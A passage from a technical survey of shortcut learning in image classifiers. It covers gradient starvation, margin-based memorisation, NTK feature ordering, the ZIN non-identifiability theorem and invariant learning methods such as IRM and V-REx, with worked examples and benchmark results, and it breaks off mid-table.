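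The definition refers to the end of training, so a delay alone doesn't satisfy it. Weight decay can make a delay permanent. If we add a penalty of 0.05 times the sum of the squared weights to the loss in the worked example, the bird's contribution stops at about 0.8 while the background's stays near 2.2, and the conflicting images remain misclassified however long training lasts. The penalty falls mainly on the bird because, unlike the background, it needs a large weight to have much effect.

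Pezeshki and colleagues also demonstrated the effect in a small nonlinear network with 500 hidden units, which had to separate two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network used both coordinates. After a small shift made a straight line just sufficient, it used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, dropout, weight decay and a different optimiser all failed to change this. Pezeshki and colleagues note that starvation can also be useful, since it may prevent overfitting when the dominant feature works equally well at test time.

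### Why memorising the exceptions can be cheaper

The classifier in the worked example could get the conflicting images right only by using the bird. With real images, a network can also recognise a particular photograph by an odd branch or a patch of light and memorise its label. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that training favours this kind of memorisation because it yields larger margins.

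Their artificial data had the same two features as the worked example, plus 298 columns of random noise to represent incidental detail. The shortcut agreed with the label in 90% of the training data and 10% of the test data. After 50,000 passes over 1,000 examples, a linear classifier got every training example right, with a loss of around 10⁻⁹, but scored below 40% on the test data. It was right on about 90% of the test examples where the shortcut agreed with the label and about 30% of those where it didn't.

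The logistic loss is never exactly zero, so the weights keep growing, and their direction approaches that of the maximum-margin classifier. This is the classifier with the shortest weight vector that still gives every training example a margin of at least 1. To see which solution is shorter, give each of the 100 images in the worked example 300 random noise values:

- **Using the bird alone** takes a weight of 1, so the vector has length 1.
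- **Using the background and memorising the exceptions** can start from a background weight of 0.2, which gives typical images a margin of 2 and conflicting ones −2. The noise must then add 3 to each conflicting image. We can multiply each conflicting image's noise values by its label, add up the five lists and scale the result to get suitable weights. Their length is about √(3² × 5/300) = 0.39, and they shift the other 95 margins by only about 0.4 either way. The whole vector has length √(0.2² + 0.39²), or about 0.44.

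Chance variation in the noise raises the second figure somewhat but leaves it well below 1, so the bird-only classifier no longer has the largest margin.

Puli and colleagues prove that a classifier relies more on the shortcut than on the core feature when conflicting examples make up less than a tenth of the data, the noise has enough dimensions relative to the number of those examples, and the shortcut's scale is large enough. The classifier then does no better than chance on new conflicting examples, whose noise it has never seen. The result also holds for some models with fewer weights than training examples, so the failure doesn't require an oversized network.

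### Starvation or margins?

The two accounts are compatible. Starvation explains why the network doesn't fit the conflicting examples until late in training, and the margin argument explains why it then memorises them. But they imply different fixes. If starvation is the main problem, the network needs more gradient for the core feature. If the main problem is margins, more training of the same kind won't help, because the shortcut is part of the solution that training is converging towards.

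Both accounts lead to the same remedy, a penalty on large outputs, so its success on images doesn't show which account is right. Puli and colleagues compared them indirectly by showing that the penalty works on their linear data, even though those data violate an assumption behind part of the starvation theory. Their own margin account does apply. The penalty pushes all margins towards the same value, and with fewer weights than examples, only the classifier that uses the core feature alone can make them all equal. This favours the margin account for linear data, but the result may not hold for deep networks.

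On CelebA, a dataset of real face photographs, the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training varied by more than 20 points depending on the learning rate and weight decay. In the best run, the loss was about 0.4 both on faces that the shortcut classifies correctly and on those it misclassifies. Puli and colleagues suggest that large, unstable steps had stopped the margins from growing. The best network also came from early in training (epoch 13), so it may simply have had less time to memorise.

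Finding these settings required auxiliary information. ERM reached 72.8% accuracy on CelebA's worst group when Puli and colleagues chose settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data, but only 57.5% when they chose by accuracy averaged over the classes, which requires no group labels. Each figure is an average of only two runs.

### Which features does a network learn first?

Two papers from 2026 use the neural tangent kernel (NTK) to study the order in which networks learn patterns. For two inputs x and x′, the kernel K(x, x′) is the dot product of the gradients of the network's output with respect to its weights. It measures how much a training step on x′ changes the output on x. If the network is infinitely wide, the kernel stays fixed during training, and we can split it into eigenfunctions, which are patterns of output over the data. The network learns these patterns independently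 of one another, at least with squared-error loss. The error in a pattern with eigenvalue λ shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate and t is time. If one pattern's eigenvalue is ten times another's, the network has removed only 37% of the error in the second pattern by the time it has removed 99% of the error in the first.

In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) argue that shortcuts are the patterns with the largest eigenvalues of the neural tangent kernel (NTK). They assume an infinitely wide linear network, unlimited data, and inputs that form round clusters. They also assume that most of the data is in clusters where the shortcut holds. Under these assumptions, the eigenvalue for a cluster's direction grows with the cluster's share of the data, so the network learns the directions of the big clusters first.

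They also calculate each cluster's final weight after training with squared error. If the cluster centres are at right angles, a cluster with share π of the data, centre at distance r from the origin and average within-cluster variance v gets a weight of πr/(v + πr²). With r = 1 and v = 0.5, a cluster with 47.5% of the data gets a weight of 0.49 and one with 2.5% gets 0.05. Reducing v to 0.001 raises these weights to 0.998 and 0.96, which almost removes the imbalance. In this model, the bigger clusters keep their advantage only because examples within a cluster differ from one another.

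The right-angle case is artificial for Waterbirds, where clusters share birds and backgrounds. Lim and colleagues therefore measured how well labels align with the top eigenfunctions in a ResNet-18 trained on Waterbirds and CelebA. Shortcut labels aligned better than the true ones. However, the researchers had chosen the shortcut labels by looking at the network's test predictions, so the better alignment is unsurprising.

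Lim and colleagues also claim that large margins aren't the only cause of shortcuts. As the penalty on outputs becomes infinitely strong, cross-entropy training approaches the squared-error solution, in which large clusters still dominate. This seems to contradict Puli and colleagues because the two papers make different assumptions about the core feature. In Puli and colleagues' data, one input gives the label exactly, so squared error would also select that input when there are more examples than weights. In Lim and colleagues' data, the clusters are blurred, and no linear classifier can give every example the same margin.

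*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (Fazla and Hashemi, 2026) uses a spiked covariance model, in which the data vary strongly along a few directions, called spikes, that carry the signal. The model has one spike for the core feature, with strength β_c, and one for the shortcut, with strength β_s. If the shortcut agrees with the label in a fraction α of the training data, the network initially learns the core feature at a rate of β_c/2 and the shortcut at a rate of β_s(2α − 1)/2. It therefore learns the shortcut faster at first if β_s(2α − 1) > β_c.

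The worked example is the case β_s = 100, β_c = 1 and α = 0.95, which gives the rates of 45 and 0.5. At α = 0.95, a shortcut needs to be only 1.11 times as strong as the core feature to be learned faster. At α = 0.75, it needs to be twice as strong. At α = 0.5, the nuisance is independent of the label, so the shortcut is never learned faster, however strong it is.

When the condition holds, the expected loss on conflicting examples first rises above its starting value of log 2 while the loss on the others falls. The proof covers only the early part of training and assumes infinite width, initial outputs that average zero, and separate sets of weights for the two features, whereas a real network passes bird and background through the same filters. Still, Fazla and Hashemi saw the predicted order in a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds. For landbirds on land, its response to the background alone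 settled much sooner than its response to the bird alone. Some methods use this order to guess which training examples conflict with the shortcut.

### Does longer training help?

In *Intervention, Not Shared Latents*, Xu, Zeng and Paisley (2026) varied the strength of the confounding and the length of training. Their network predicted sounds from artificial feature vectors, rather than classes from images. Each input encoded one of eight events, which determined the sound, and one of eight appearances, which didn't affect it. They made the event's signal weaker than the appearance's. With probability ρ, the appearance was the one paired with the event; otherwise it was random. The table gives the squared error on test data in which event and appearance are independent.

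| Length of training | ρ = 0.80 | ρ = 0.90 | ρ = 0.95 | ρ = 0.99 | ρ = 1.00 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 400 steps | 0.0033 | 0.0049 | 0.0099 | 0.0519 | 0.1046 |
| 1,500 steps | 0.0018 | 0.0021 | 0.0028 | 0.0216 | 0.1131 |
| 6,000 steps | 0.0010 | 0.0011 | 0.0012 | 0.0015 | 0.1320 |

Longer training almost eliminated the shortcut at 0.95 or below, and did so more slowly at 0.99, but reinforced it at 1.00. Similarly, in the worked example, if all 100 backgrounds match the label, the background's contribution stays exactly 100 times the bird's, and further training only makes the classifier more confident.

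The rise from 0.1046 to 0.1320 may be partly noise, since Xu and colleagues report an error of 0.18 for a 3,000-step run at full confounding elsewhere in the paper. The safer conclusion is that longer training doesn't help at full confounding. Enlarging the network from 2,700 to 1.1 million weights also left the error there about the same. Making the core feature clearer did help. When they strengthened the event's signal from 0.2 to 4 times a reference scale, the error fell from 0.263 to 0.0027, although the confounding was still complete. A network can therefore learn the core feature if it is available enough, even when the labels don't distinguish it from the shortcut.

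The improvement at 0.95 seems to conflict with Puli and colleagues' result, where the classifier still relied on its shortcut after 50,000 passes through the data at a correlation of 0.9. Memorisation probably explains the difference. Xu and colleagues appear to have generated new examples for each training step, so their network kept receiving exceptions it hadn't seen and could only classify them correctly by using the event. Puli and colleagues' classifier was trained on the same hundred or so exceptions in every pass. Waterbirds is closer to Puli and colleagues' setup because its 240 conflicting images also repeat in every pass, so more training gives the network more chances to memorise them.

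## Can images and labels alone show which feature is the nuisance?

Longer training could remove the shortcut in Xu and colleagues' experiment, where the core feature determined the target exactly. But Lin and colleagues prove in the ZIN paper that when the core feature is less reliable than the nuisance, even unlimited data may not show which is which. They define the core features as the direct causes of the label, because the way a label depends on its causes stays the same when other parts of the data-generating process change.

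### Two explanations of one dataset

Their example has a binary label and two binary features, which we can call shape and colour. Shape matches the label in 75% of examples and colour in 85%. The data come from two environments of equal size, and nobody has recorded which example came from which. Two processes could have produced them:

- *Shape is the core feature.* A fair coin sets the shape, and the label copies the shape with probability 0.75. The colour then copies the label, with probability 0.8 in environment 1 and 0.9 in environment 2. This is how Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST.
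- *Colour is the core feature.* A fair coin sets the colour, and the label copies the colour with probability 0.85. The shape then copies the label, with probability 0.8 in environment 1 and 0.7 in environment 2.

If shape is the core feature, both shape and colour match the label in 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375 of the pooled data. Only shape matches in 0.75 × 0.15 = 0.1125, only colour in 0.25 × 0.85 = 0.2125, and neither in 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375. If colour is the core feature, the proportions are the same, because we multiply the same numbers in the opposite order.

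| | Shape core, env. 1 | Shape core, env. 2 | Shape core, pooled | Colour core, env. 1 | Colour core, env. 2 | Colour core, pooled |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Both match the label | 0.600 | 0.675 | 0.6375 | 0.680 | 0.595 | 0.6375 |
| Only shape matches | 0.150 | 0.075 | 0.1125 | 0.120 | 0.105 | 0.1125 |
| Only colour matches | 0.200 | 0.225 | 0.2125 | 0.170 | 0.255 | 0.2125 |
| Neither matches | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.0375 | 0.030 | 0.045 | 0.0375 |

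The pooled columns are identical, so no amount of pooled data can distinguish the two processes. The processes do differ within the separate environments. If shape is the core feature, it matches the label 75% of the time in both environments, while colour's match rate rises from 80% to 90%. If colour is the core feature, it matches 85% of the time in both, while shape's rate falls from 80% to 70%.

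Compromising between the two features doesn't help much either. Suppose that at test time the core feature is as reliable as it was in training, but the nuisance matches the label only 10% of the time. Consider a classifier that gives the shared answer when shape and colour agree. When they disagree, it follows shape in a fraction q of the images and colour in the rest. Its test accuracy is 0.10 + 0.65q if shape is the core feature and 0.85 − 0.75q if colour is. The highest accuracy it can guarantee in both cases is about 45%, at q = 0.54, which is worse than guessing.

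### The general theorem

Lin and colleagues' Theorem 1 extends the example to essentially any data of this kind. If core features X_v and nuisance features X_s produce a pooled distribution P(X, Y) of inputs and labels, then another division into core features X_v′ and nuisance features X_s′ produces the same distribution, and X_v′ includes at least one of the original nuisance features.

The proof swaps the roles of the two features. We can factor any joint distribution in whatever order we like, so we can write

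P(X_v, X_s, Y) = P(X_s) · P(Y | X_s) · P(X_v | Y, X_s)

and read the right-hand side as a recipe:

1. Draw the nuisance feature from its own distribution.
2. Draw a random number η between 0 and 1, and convert it into a label using the probabilities of the labels given that nuisance. In the digit example, if the colour indicates label 1, the label is 0 when η is at most 0.15 and 1 otherwise.
3. Draw the original core feature from its distribution given the label and the nuisance.

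The label is now a function of the old nuisance feature and independent noise, so the old nuisance has become a core feature by Lin and colleagues' definition. If there are several core features, swapping one of them is enough.

The recipe works for any degree of confounding, but it matters less in the independent case, because P(Y | X_s) is then the same for every value of the nuisance. The new "cause" therefore has no effect on the label, and nobody would want a classifier to use it.

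### The same methods on two opposite datasets

Lin and colleagues also turned the second process into a dataset, MCOLOR, which has the same digits and colours as Colored MNIST but makes colour the core feature. Of the four methods they compared, LfF trains two networks, the second mainly on examples that the first misclassifies. EIIL uses the errors of an ERM model to split the data into environments. IRM receives the true environments and looks for features for which the same classifier is best in every environment.

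The table's two right-hand columns give estimates of q, the share of disagreements in which the classifier follows shape. The estimates come from solving the two formulas above for q, and are rough because the formulas don't account for misread digits.

| Method | Environments given | Test accuracy, shape core | Test accuracy, colour core | q, shape core | q, colour core |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
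| ERM | no | 14.5% | 80.1% | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| LfF | no | 21.2% | 74.2% | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| EIIL | no | 67.2% | 17.8% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| IRM | yes | 66.4% | 84.7% | 0.87 | 0.00 |

ERM, LfF and EIIL each behaved almost identically on the two datasets, as expected, because the pooled training data have the same distribution. Their test scores differ because opposite behaviour scores well on the two tests. Only IRM switched from shape to colour when the core feature changed. It came within 6 points of a network trained on the core feature alone in one case (72.1%) and matched it in the other (85.0%).

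*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2020) reported that EIIL beat invariant learning methods on Colored MNIST without using environment labels. EIIL succeeded there because it assumes that an ERM model depends mainly on the nuisance, which is true on that dataset. On MCOLOR, the ERM model depends mainly on the core feature, so EIIL discards the core feature instead of the nuisance.

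### What an extra variable has to do

Lin and colleagues' own method, also called ZIN, needs an additional variable Z for each training example, such as the time or place of a photograph. A function ρ(Z) sorts the examples into K environments. For a set of features Φ, ZIN compares one shared classifier ω with a separate classifier ω_k fitted to each environment, and minimises

R(ω, Φ) + λ Σ_k [R_k(ω, Φ) − R_k(ω_k, Φ)],

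where R is the average loss on all the data, R_k is the part of it that comes from environment k, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If the features have the same relation to the label everywhere, the separate classifiers have no advantage and the penalty is zero. Meanwhile ρ looks for the division that makes the penalty as large as possible, to expose features whose relation to the label varies.

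Whether this works depends on two conditions, both involving the conditional entropy H(Y | A). This is the uncertainty about the label that remains once we know A, and also the lowest cross-entropy loss any classifier can reach from A.

- *Z adds nothing to the core features.* For every ρ, H(Y | X_v, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | X_v). Otherwise some division of the data would make a core feature look unstable.
- *Z exposes every nuisance feature.* For each nuisance feature X_s^k, there is some ρ and some C > 0 with H(Y | X_s^k) − H(Y | X_s^k, ρ(Z)) ≥ C. In words, knowing the environment must change what that feature implies about the label.

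In the digit example, let shape be the core feature and let Z be the environment. The uncertainty about the label given shape is 0.811 bits, with or without Z. Given colour, it is 0.610 bits without Z and 0.595 with it, so both conditions hold, but C is only about 0.014 bits. Because C is so small, the penalty needs a large weight λ. Using shape and colour together gives a loss of 0.511 bits and a penalty of 0.012, while shape alone gives a loss of 0.811 and no penalty. Shape alone therefore has the lower total only if λ is above about 24.

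But λ can't be arbitrarily large, because it also multiplies any errors in fitting the classifiers. Lin and colleagues' guarantee (their Theorem 2) therefore sets both a lower and an upper limit on λ. It also assumes that every feature adds some information about the label that the others lack, and that adding a feature can't make the penalty on a nuisance vanish. Under similar assumptions, they prove that both conditions are necessary for ZIN. If Z adds to the core features or leaves a nuisance unexposed, some other set of features beats the correct one. Another method might need different conditions.

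Z must add no information about the label beyond what the core features provide, which rules out direct causes and effects of the label. In the extreme case where Z is a copy of the label, dividing the digits by Z gives environments in which every example has the same label, so a classifier trained separately in each environment reaches zero loss without using the image. The penalty on a feature then equals all the uncertainty about the label that remains when the feature is known. This is 0.811 bits for shape and 0.610 bits for colour, so shape, the core feature, gets the larger penalty. A caption that the photographer wrote after identifying the bird would cause a milder version of this problem. The time of the photograph is suitable if it affects the label only by affecting which birds are there to photograph.

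In one of Lin and colleagues' experiments, a partly unsuitable variable helped, but less than a more suitable one did. They trained models to classify land cover from satellite measurements taken outside Africa and tested them on data from Africa. ERM scored 58.3%, ZIN with location as Z 66.1%, and ZIN with climate as Z 62.5%. Lin and colleagues attribute the weaker result with climate to the information climate carries about land cover. EIIL scored 64.8% with no extra variable, so a badly chosen Z can give worse results than a method that uses no Z but whose assumption happens to hold.

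The CelebA task was to predict whether a person is smiling, in a sample where smiling was confounded with gender. ZIN received no gender labels, only up to seven other attributes: young, blond hair, eyeglasses, high cheekbones, big nose, bags under the eyes and chubby.

| Method | Extra information | Worst test accuracy |
|---|---|---:|
| ERM | none | 47.6% |
| EIIL | none | 50.5% |
| ZIN | 1 attribute | 47.6% |
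| ZIN | 4 attributes | 63.5% |
| ZIN | 7 attributes | 67.3% |
| IRM | gender | 75.0% |

A single attribute gave no improvement, and seven recovered most of the difference between ERM and IRM. Using seven takes a fair amount of work, though, because someone has to annotate them in every training image. The attributes may also violate Lin and colleagues' own conditions, since smiling lifts the cheeks and "high cheekbones" is therefore plausibly an effect of the label. If so, either ZIN can work despite some violation or the other attributes made up for it. Lin and colleagues don't report results for each attribute separately, so we can't tell which.

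### How much variation is enough?

Even when the conditions are met, the signal may still be too weak to use. In another experiment, Lin and colleagues generated data in which the nuisance was 99.9% reliable in the first half of a period and less reliable in the second. The core feature was 80% reliable throughout, and ZIN was given the time as Z. When the nuisance's reliability fell to 70% in the second half, ZIN's worst test accuracy was 75.4%. When it fell only to 90%, the worst accuracy was 64.7%. IRM, which was given the true halves, did less than a point better in each case, so the limit came from the data rather than from having to discover the environments.

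In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) derive how the amount of data needed depends on how much nuisance features vary between environments. They define a separation γ as the difference between environments in a nuisance feature's average value, for a given value of the core features. If γ is zero, the core features can be unidentifiable even with environment labels and unlimited data. In a linear model with normally distributed features, and with nuisances that shift along with the label, the number of examples needed per environment grows as 1/γ², so halving γ quadruples it. A few very different environments can therefore be more useful than many similar ones. The environments must also vary every nuisance direction, because a large shift in one feature gives no information about another.

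Zhou and colleagues also prove that identifying the core features may require too much computation. They construct data, from as few as two environments, for which an exhaustive search finds the core direction with a moderate number of examples. But any fast algorithm that found it would also solve a search problem that they assume is intractable. That assumption is unproven, and they designed the data to be a worst case, so there is no particular reason to think that photographs are this hard.

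### Could the image supply its own extra variable?

The title of *Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) seems to contradict Lin and colleagues' theorem. The paper's method, TIVA, searches the input for a part that is statistically independent of the label and uses that part as Z. In bird photographs, for example, the light might reveal the season. If the season affects how many waterbirds come ashore but not which species appear, TIVA could use the light to divide the photographs into useful environments.

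The proof assumes faithfulness, which means that every independence in the data comes from the causal structure and not from effects that happen to cancel out. Under faithfulness, a part of the input that is independent of the label can't be an effect of it. Such a part adds no information about the label once the core features are known, as ZIN requires of Z. To serve as Z, it must also expose every nuisance feature.

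Tan and colleagues correctly state that this is consistent with the impossibility result, because they add assumptions about the data. The digit example satisfies none of them. Neither shape nor colour is independent of the label, so TIVA has nothing to select. A network that can compute new features from the image could find one that seems to qualify, which is whether shape and colour match. They match in 67.5% of the examples with either label, the sort of coincidence that faithfulness excludes. Using this feature as Z would be a mistake. Shape predicts the label correctly in 94% of the images where the two match and in 35% of those where they don't, so the core feature looks very unstable. Shape and colour together incur no penalty, because Z is computed from them, so the method would keep both.

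### Related limits on what a network represents

Lin and colleagues compare their theorem to an earlier one about learning disentangled representations without labels. In a disentangled representation, each factor of variation, such as pose or lighting, has its own component. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove the earlier theorem in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. For two or more independent factors z, there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f for which f(z) has the same distribution as z, although every component of f(z) depends on every component of z.

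For example, suppose that pose z₁ and lighting z₂ are independent and each follows a standard bell curve. Then (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2 are also independent and follow the same bell curve, yet each mixes pose with lighting. A process that starts from the mixed factors can produce the same images, so images alone can't show which pair is real. Labels make the independent case much easier, at least for a classifier's output, as Xiao and colleagues showed by training networks on random backgrounds. Under confounding, labels aren't enough either, by Lin and colleagues' theorem.

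Locatello and colleagues caution that their theorem doesn't make disentanglement impossible in practice, since real images may have structure that a suitable inductive bias can exploit. They trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) reports that the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores, with the rest due to settings and random seeds. Settings that had worked on another dataset beat a random choice just 59.3% of the time. Some runs did score well, but Locatello and colleagues found no way to recognise them without labels for the factors, so an inductive bias that works only in some runs still needs an auxiliary signal to select them.

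Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024) prove a more optimistic theorem in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*. They model each class as a direction in a space of underlying factors, with the images of that class scattered evenly around it. A classifier with the lowest possible cross-entropy then recovers all the factors, up to a linear transformation, if there are enough classes, their directions are sufficiently varied, and no two sets of factors give the same image.

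"All the factors" includes the nuisances, so the result doesn't show which factors to ignore. In this model, confounding would mean that the class directions differ in background as well as in bird. The last layer's weights recover those directions, so the classifier would use the background. The result may help explain why probes can read so many properties from ordinary classifiers. It probably doesn't apply with only two classes, as in Waterbirds, unless there are very few factors.

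Sevetlidis observed that an invariant output doesn't guarantee an invariant representation, and he developed this into a general criterion. A network can be written as c ∘ h, where h computes the representation and c is the last layer. The *fibre* of a predictor is the set of all allowed pairs (h, c) that produce it. A property of the representation is identifiable from the predictor if and only if it is the same for every pair in the fibre.

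Sevetlidis also added information that the last layer ignores to the representations of real networks. On OfficeHome, which has pictures of the same kinds of object in several visual styles, adding the style label raised the accuracy of a probe for style from 67% to 100%. Such results hold by construction, and don't show which representations training tends to find within a fibre.

The criterion also indicates that it could help to restrict the allowed networks, measure the representation directly, or add a rule that picks one pair from each fibre. An inductive bias could act as such a rule and produce an invariant representation without any auxiliary signal. Sevetlidis counts the biases of optimisation and initialisation among these rules. But choosing a pair from each fibre is a separate problem from the one that Lin and colleagues studied, which is about the features that a classifier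 should use.

### What the theorem leaves possible

Lin and colleagues' theorem rules out a method that finds the core features for every possible source of data, but not one that finds them for the sources we actually encounter. We can see the difference by applying the role swap to Waterbirds. Suppose we choose the background first. We then label water backgrounds "waterbird" with probability 85% and land backgrounds "landbird" with probability 98%, and paste in a bird that fits the label. This produces the same proportions as the training set, but makes the background the cause of the label.

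We reject this account of Waterbirds because we know experts identified the birds by looking at them. That knowledge isn't in the images or the labels, but a method can build in a version of it as an assumption. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) calls a task a "perception task" when the core feature predicts the training labels perfectly and the nuisance doesn't. If we assume a task is of this kind, the labels are enough to identify the core feature, since it is the one that predicts them without exception.

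With unlimited data and a perfect optimiser, even ordinary training (ERM) would find the right rule on such a task. ERM's failure on Waterbirds, where it can memorise the few exceptions, is therefore not an instance of the theorem. Lin and colleagues' guarantee for ZIN doesn't cover Waterbirds either, because once the bird is known, the background adds no information and incurs no penalty. They expect most real labels to be noisy enough that this doesn't happen.

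The assumption that the core feature predicts the label perfectly fails in Colored MNIST, where label noise makes shape less reliable than colour. It also cannot identify the nuisance under full confounding, where the nuisance predicts the label perfectly too. Learning then needs a different bias, such as EIIL's assumption that whatever ERM relies on is the nuisance. This has worked on photographs as well as digits. Creager and colleagues found that EIIL clearly improved on ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

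No single bias of this sort is likely to suit natural images in general. Colour is a nuisance for recognising cars but a core feature for judging whether a tomato is ripe, and a network can learn it equally easily in both tasks. A method that avoids relying on easy features would do well on the cars and badly on the tomatoes. If the labels are noisy, the training data might not show whether colour is a nuisance or a core feature.

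## Does dividing the data into environments reveal the invariant feature?

In Lin and colleagues' digit example, one could identify the core feature from the separate environments but not from the pooled data. Environment labels are sometimes missing only because someone discarded them. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the makers of MNIST shuffled digits from different writers together to make the training and test sets alike. This removed the evidence about which properties of a digit are stable from writer to writer.

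Environment labels help mainly when confounding is partial. If waterbirds always appeared on water at every site and other birds never did, the background would predict the label as well as the bird does, and comparing sites couldn't separate the two.

### From causes to an invariant classifier

In *Causal Inference Using Invariant Prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2016) introduced a method for finding causes based on the stability of causal relations, which Lin and colleagues also rely on. An intervention changes how some variable in a system is generated. As long as no intervention changes how the label itself is generated, we can search for the label's causes by looking for relations that are the same in every environment.

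Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate this with a numerical label y, one cause x₁ and one effect x₂:

1. Draw x₁ from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance σ².
2. Add noise, also with variance σ², to get y.
3. Add noise with variance 1 to y to get x₂.

If σ² is 10 in one environment and 20 in another, least-squares regression gives these weights:

| Inputs used | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
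| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 |

Only the regression on the cause has the same weight in both environments. ERM would use both inputs and rely almost entirely on the effect, which tracks y more closely than the cause does. Its error could then be arbitrarily large, because a new environment could set x₂ to any number.

Peters and colleagues' method tries every subset of the inputs, fits a regression in each environment, and keeps the subsets whose errors have the same distribution in every environment. It would reject x₁, the correct feature here, because the errors from regressing on x₁ have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The method also doesn't suit photographs, because the number of subsets doubles with each additional input and no single pixel causes a label.

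Arjovsky and colleagues' alternative, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), searches over representations instead of subsets. It looks for a representation Φ and a last layer w that solve

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ), subject to w ∈ argmin over w̄ of Rₑ(w̄ ∘ Φ) for every environment e,

where Rₑ is the average loss in environment e. The problem has two levels. The inner level requires w to be the best possible last layer in every environment separately. The outer level picks the most accurate combination that meets this requirement, which matters because a representation that discards the whole image would also meet it. With cross-entropy or squared error, the inner requirement means that images with the same representation have the same average label in every environment. In Colored MNIST, shape passes and colour fails.

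Solving the inner problem again at every training step would be expensive, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced it with a penalty. One option was to fit a last layer in each environment and measure how far it is from w. But if Φ shrinks the effect x₂ almost to nothing, the fitted layer simply gives it an enormous weight to compensate, so this distance jumps at exactly the solution we want. They instead fixed the last layer as multiplication by 1 and penalised the slope of each environment's loss at that value:

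minimise Σₑ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ · |∇_w Rₑ(w · Φ) at w = 1|²].

If the slope isn't zero, scaling all the outputs up or down would lower the loss in that environment, so the fixed layer isn't the best one there. This practical version, called IRMv1, reached 66.9% accuracy on the Colored MNIST test set, where colour usually indicates the wrong label. ERM reached 17.1%, and a network that saw only greyscale digits reached 73.0%.

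### Equal losses instead of equal classifiers

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, start by observing that new environments may differ from the training ones in the same way that the training ones differ from each other, but by more. This is exactly true of Colored MNIST. A classifier that follows colour is wrong on 20% of the images in one training environment and 10% in the other. The test environment, where colour is wrong 90% of the time, amounts to eight times the first environment minus seven times the second (8 × 20% − 7 × 10% = 90%). A classifier that follows shape is wrong 25% of the time in both training environments, so its error in the test environment is also 25% (8 × 25% − 7 × 25% = 25%).

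One version of their method minimises the worst loss over all such weighted sums, with a limit on how negative the weights can be. They found it simpler and more stable to penalise differences between the losses directly. This version, V-REx, minimises

Σₑ Rₑ + β · Var(R₁, …, R_m).

If we use error rates as the losses, the objective is 0.30 + 0.0025β for following colour and 0.50 for following shape, so following shape gives the lower value once β is above 80.

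V-REx scored 68.7% on Colored MNIST, about the same as IRM. It did better than IRM when the two training environments also contained different proportions of each digit or shade. But neither method was easy to tune. Krueger and colleagues tried 340 random settings for each degree of imbalance. In some strongly imbalanced cases, IRM beat chance in none of the trials, and V-REx beat chance in only 2% to 24% of them.

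Equal losses are also the wrong goal if some environments are harder than others. Suppose one hospital's scanner produces blurry images. Even the best classifier will have a higher loss there, so V-REx can equalise the losses only by doing worse at the other hospitals. IRM doesn't have this problem, because the same last layer can be optimal in two environments even if its loss differs between them. In simulations where label noise varied between environments, Krueger and colleagues found that IRM succeeded and V-REx did poorly.

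### Too few environments

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) shows how many environments IRM needs when each feature follows a normal distribution whose mean depends on the label. The means of the core features are the same in every environment, and those of the nuisance features vary. When the inputs are a linear mixture of these features and the representation is also linear, IRM's best solution uses only the core features if and only if there are more environments than nuisance features.

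With fewer environments, changes in one nuisance feature can cancel out changes in another. Suppose water and reeds both suggest a waterbird. At one site, water has a strength of 1 and reeds 0.5, where strength is the distance of a feature's centre from zero in standard deviations. At another site, the strengths are swapped. The sum of the two features is equally informative at both sites, so IRM keeps it. If the bird itself has a strength of 1, the bird alone gives 84% accuracy, and adding the sum raises this to 93% at both sites. If water and reeds later suggest landbirds just as strongly, accuracy falls to 47%. A third site where both have a strength of 0.5 would have prevented this, because no combination of water and reeds is equally informative at all three sites.

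Any collection of photographs probably has far more nuisance features than environments. Colored MNIST has only one nuisance feature, which may be why two environments were enough. But the number of environments needed also depends on how they differ. Arjovsky and colleagues ran simulations with ten causes and ten effects of the label, and IRM, trained on three environments, estimated the causal weights more accurately than ERM, in most cases by orders of magnitude. Each environment had its own noise level, which affected all ten effects together, so changes in one effect probably could do little to offset changes in another.

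Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a nonlinear network can pass IRM's check and still rely on nuisance features. Their network ignores these features on images close to the training environments and uses them as ERM would on all other images. When there are many nuisance features, hardly any training images fall in the second group, so using the features there barely affects the penalty. In an environment far from the training ones, nearly all images fall in that group, and the network gets almost every image wrong if the nuisances also point to the wrong labels strongly enough. The proof shows only that such a network exists and scores well on the IRMv1 objective, not that gradient descent would find such a contrived solution.

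### What the gradient penalty misses

IRMv1 can also fail when there are plenty of environments, because it checks only whether rescaling the outputs would reduce the loss, whereas IRM's definition compares every possible last layer. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) show the difference in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* with a simplified Colored MNIST. Labels are +1 or −1, shape matches the label 90% of the time, and colour matches it 80% of the time in one environment and 75% in the other. The loss is half the squared error. The table gives outputs for images whose shape indicates +1.

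| | Best output, environment 1 | Best output, environment 2 | Ideal IRM | Relaxed IRM |
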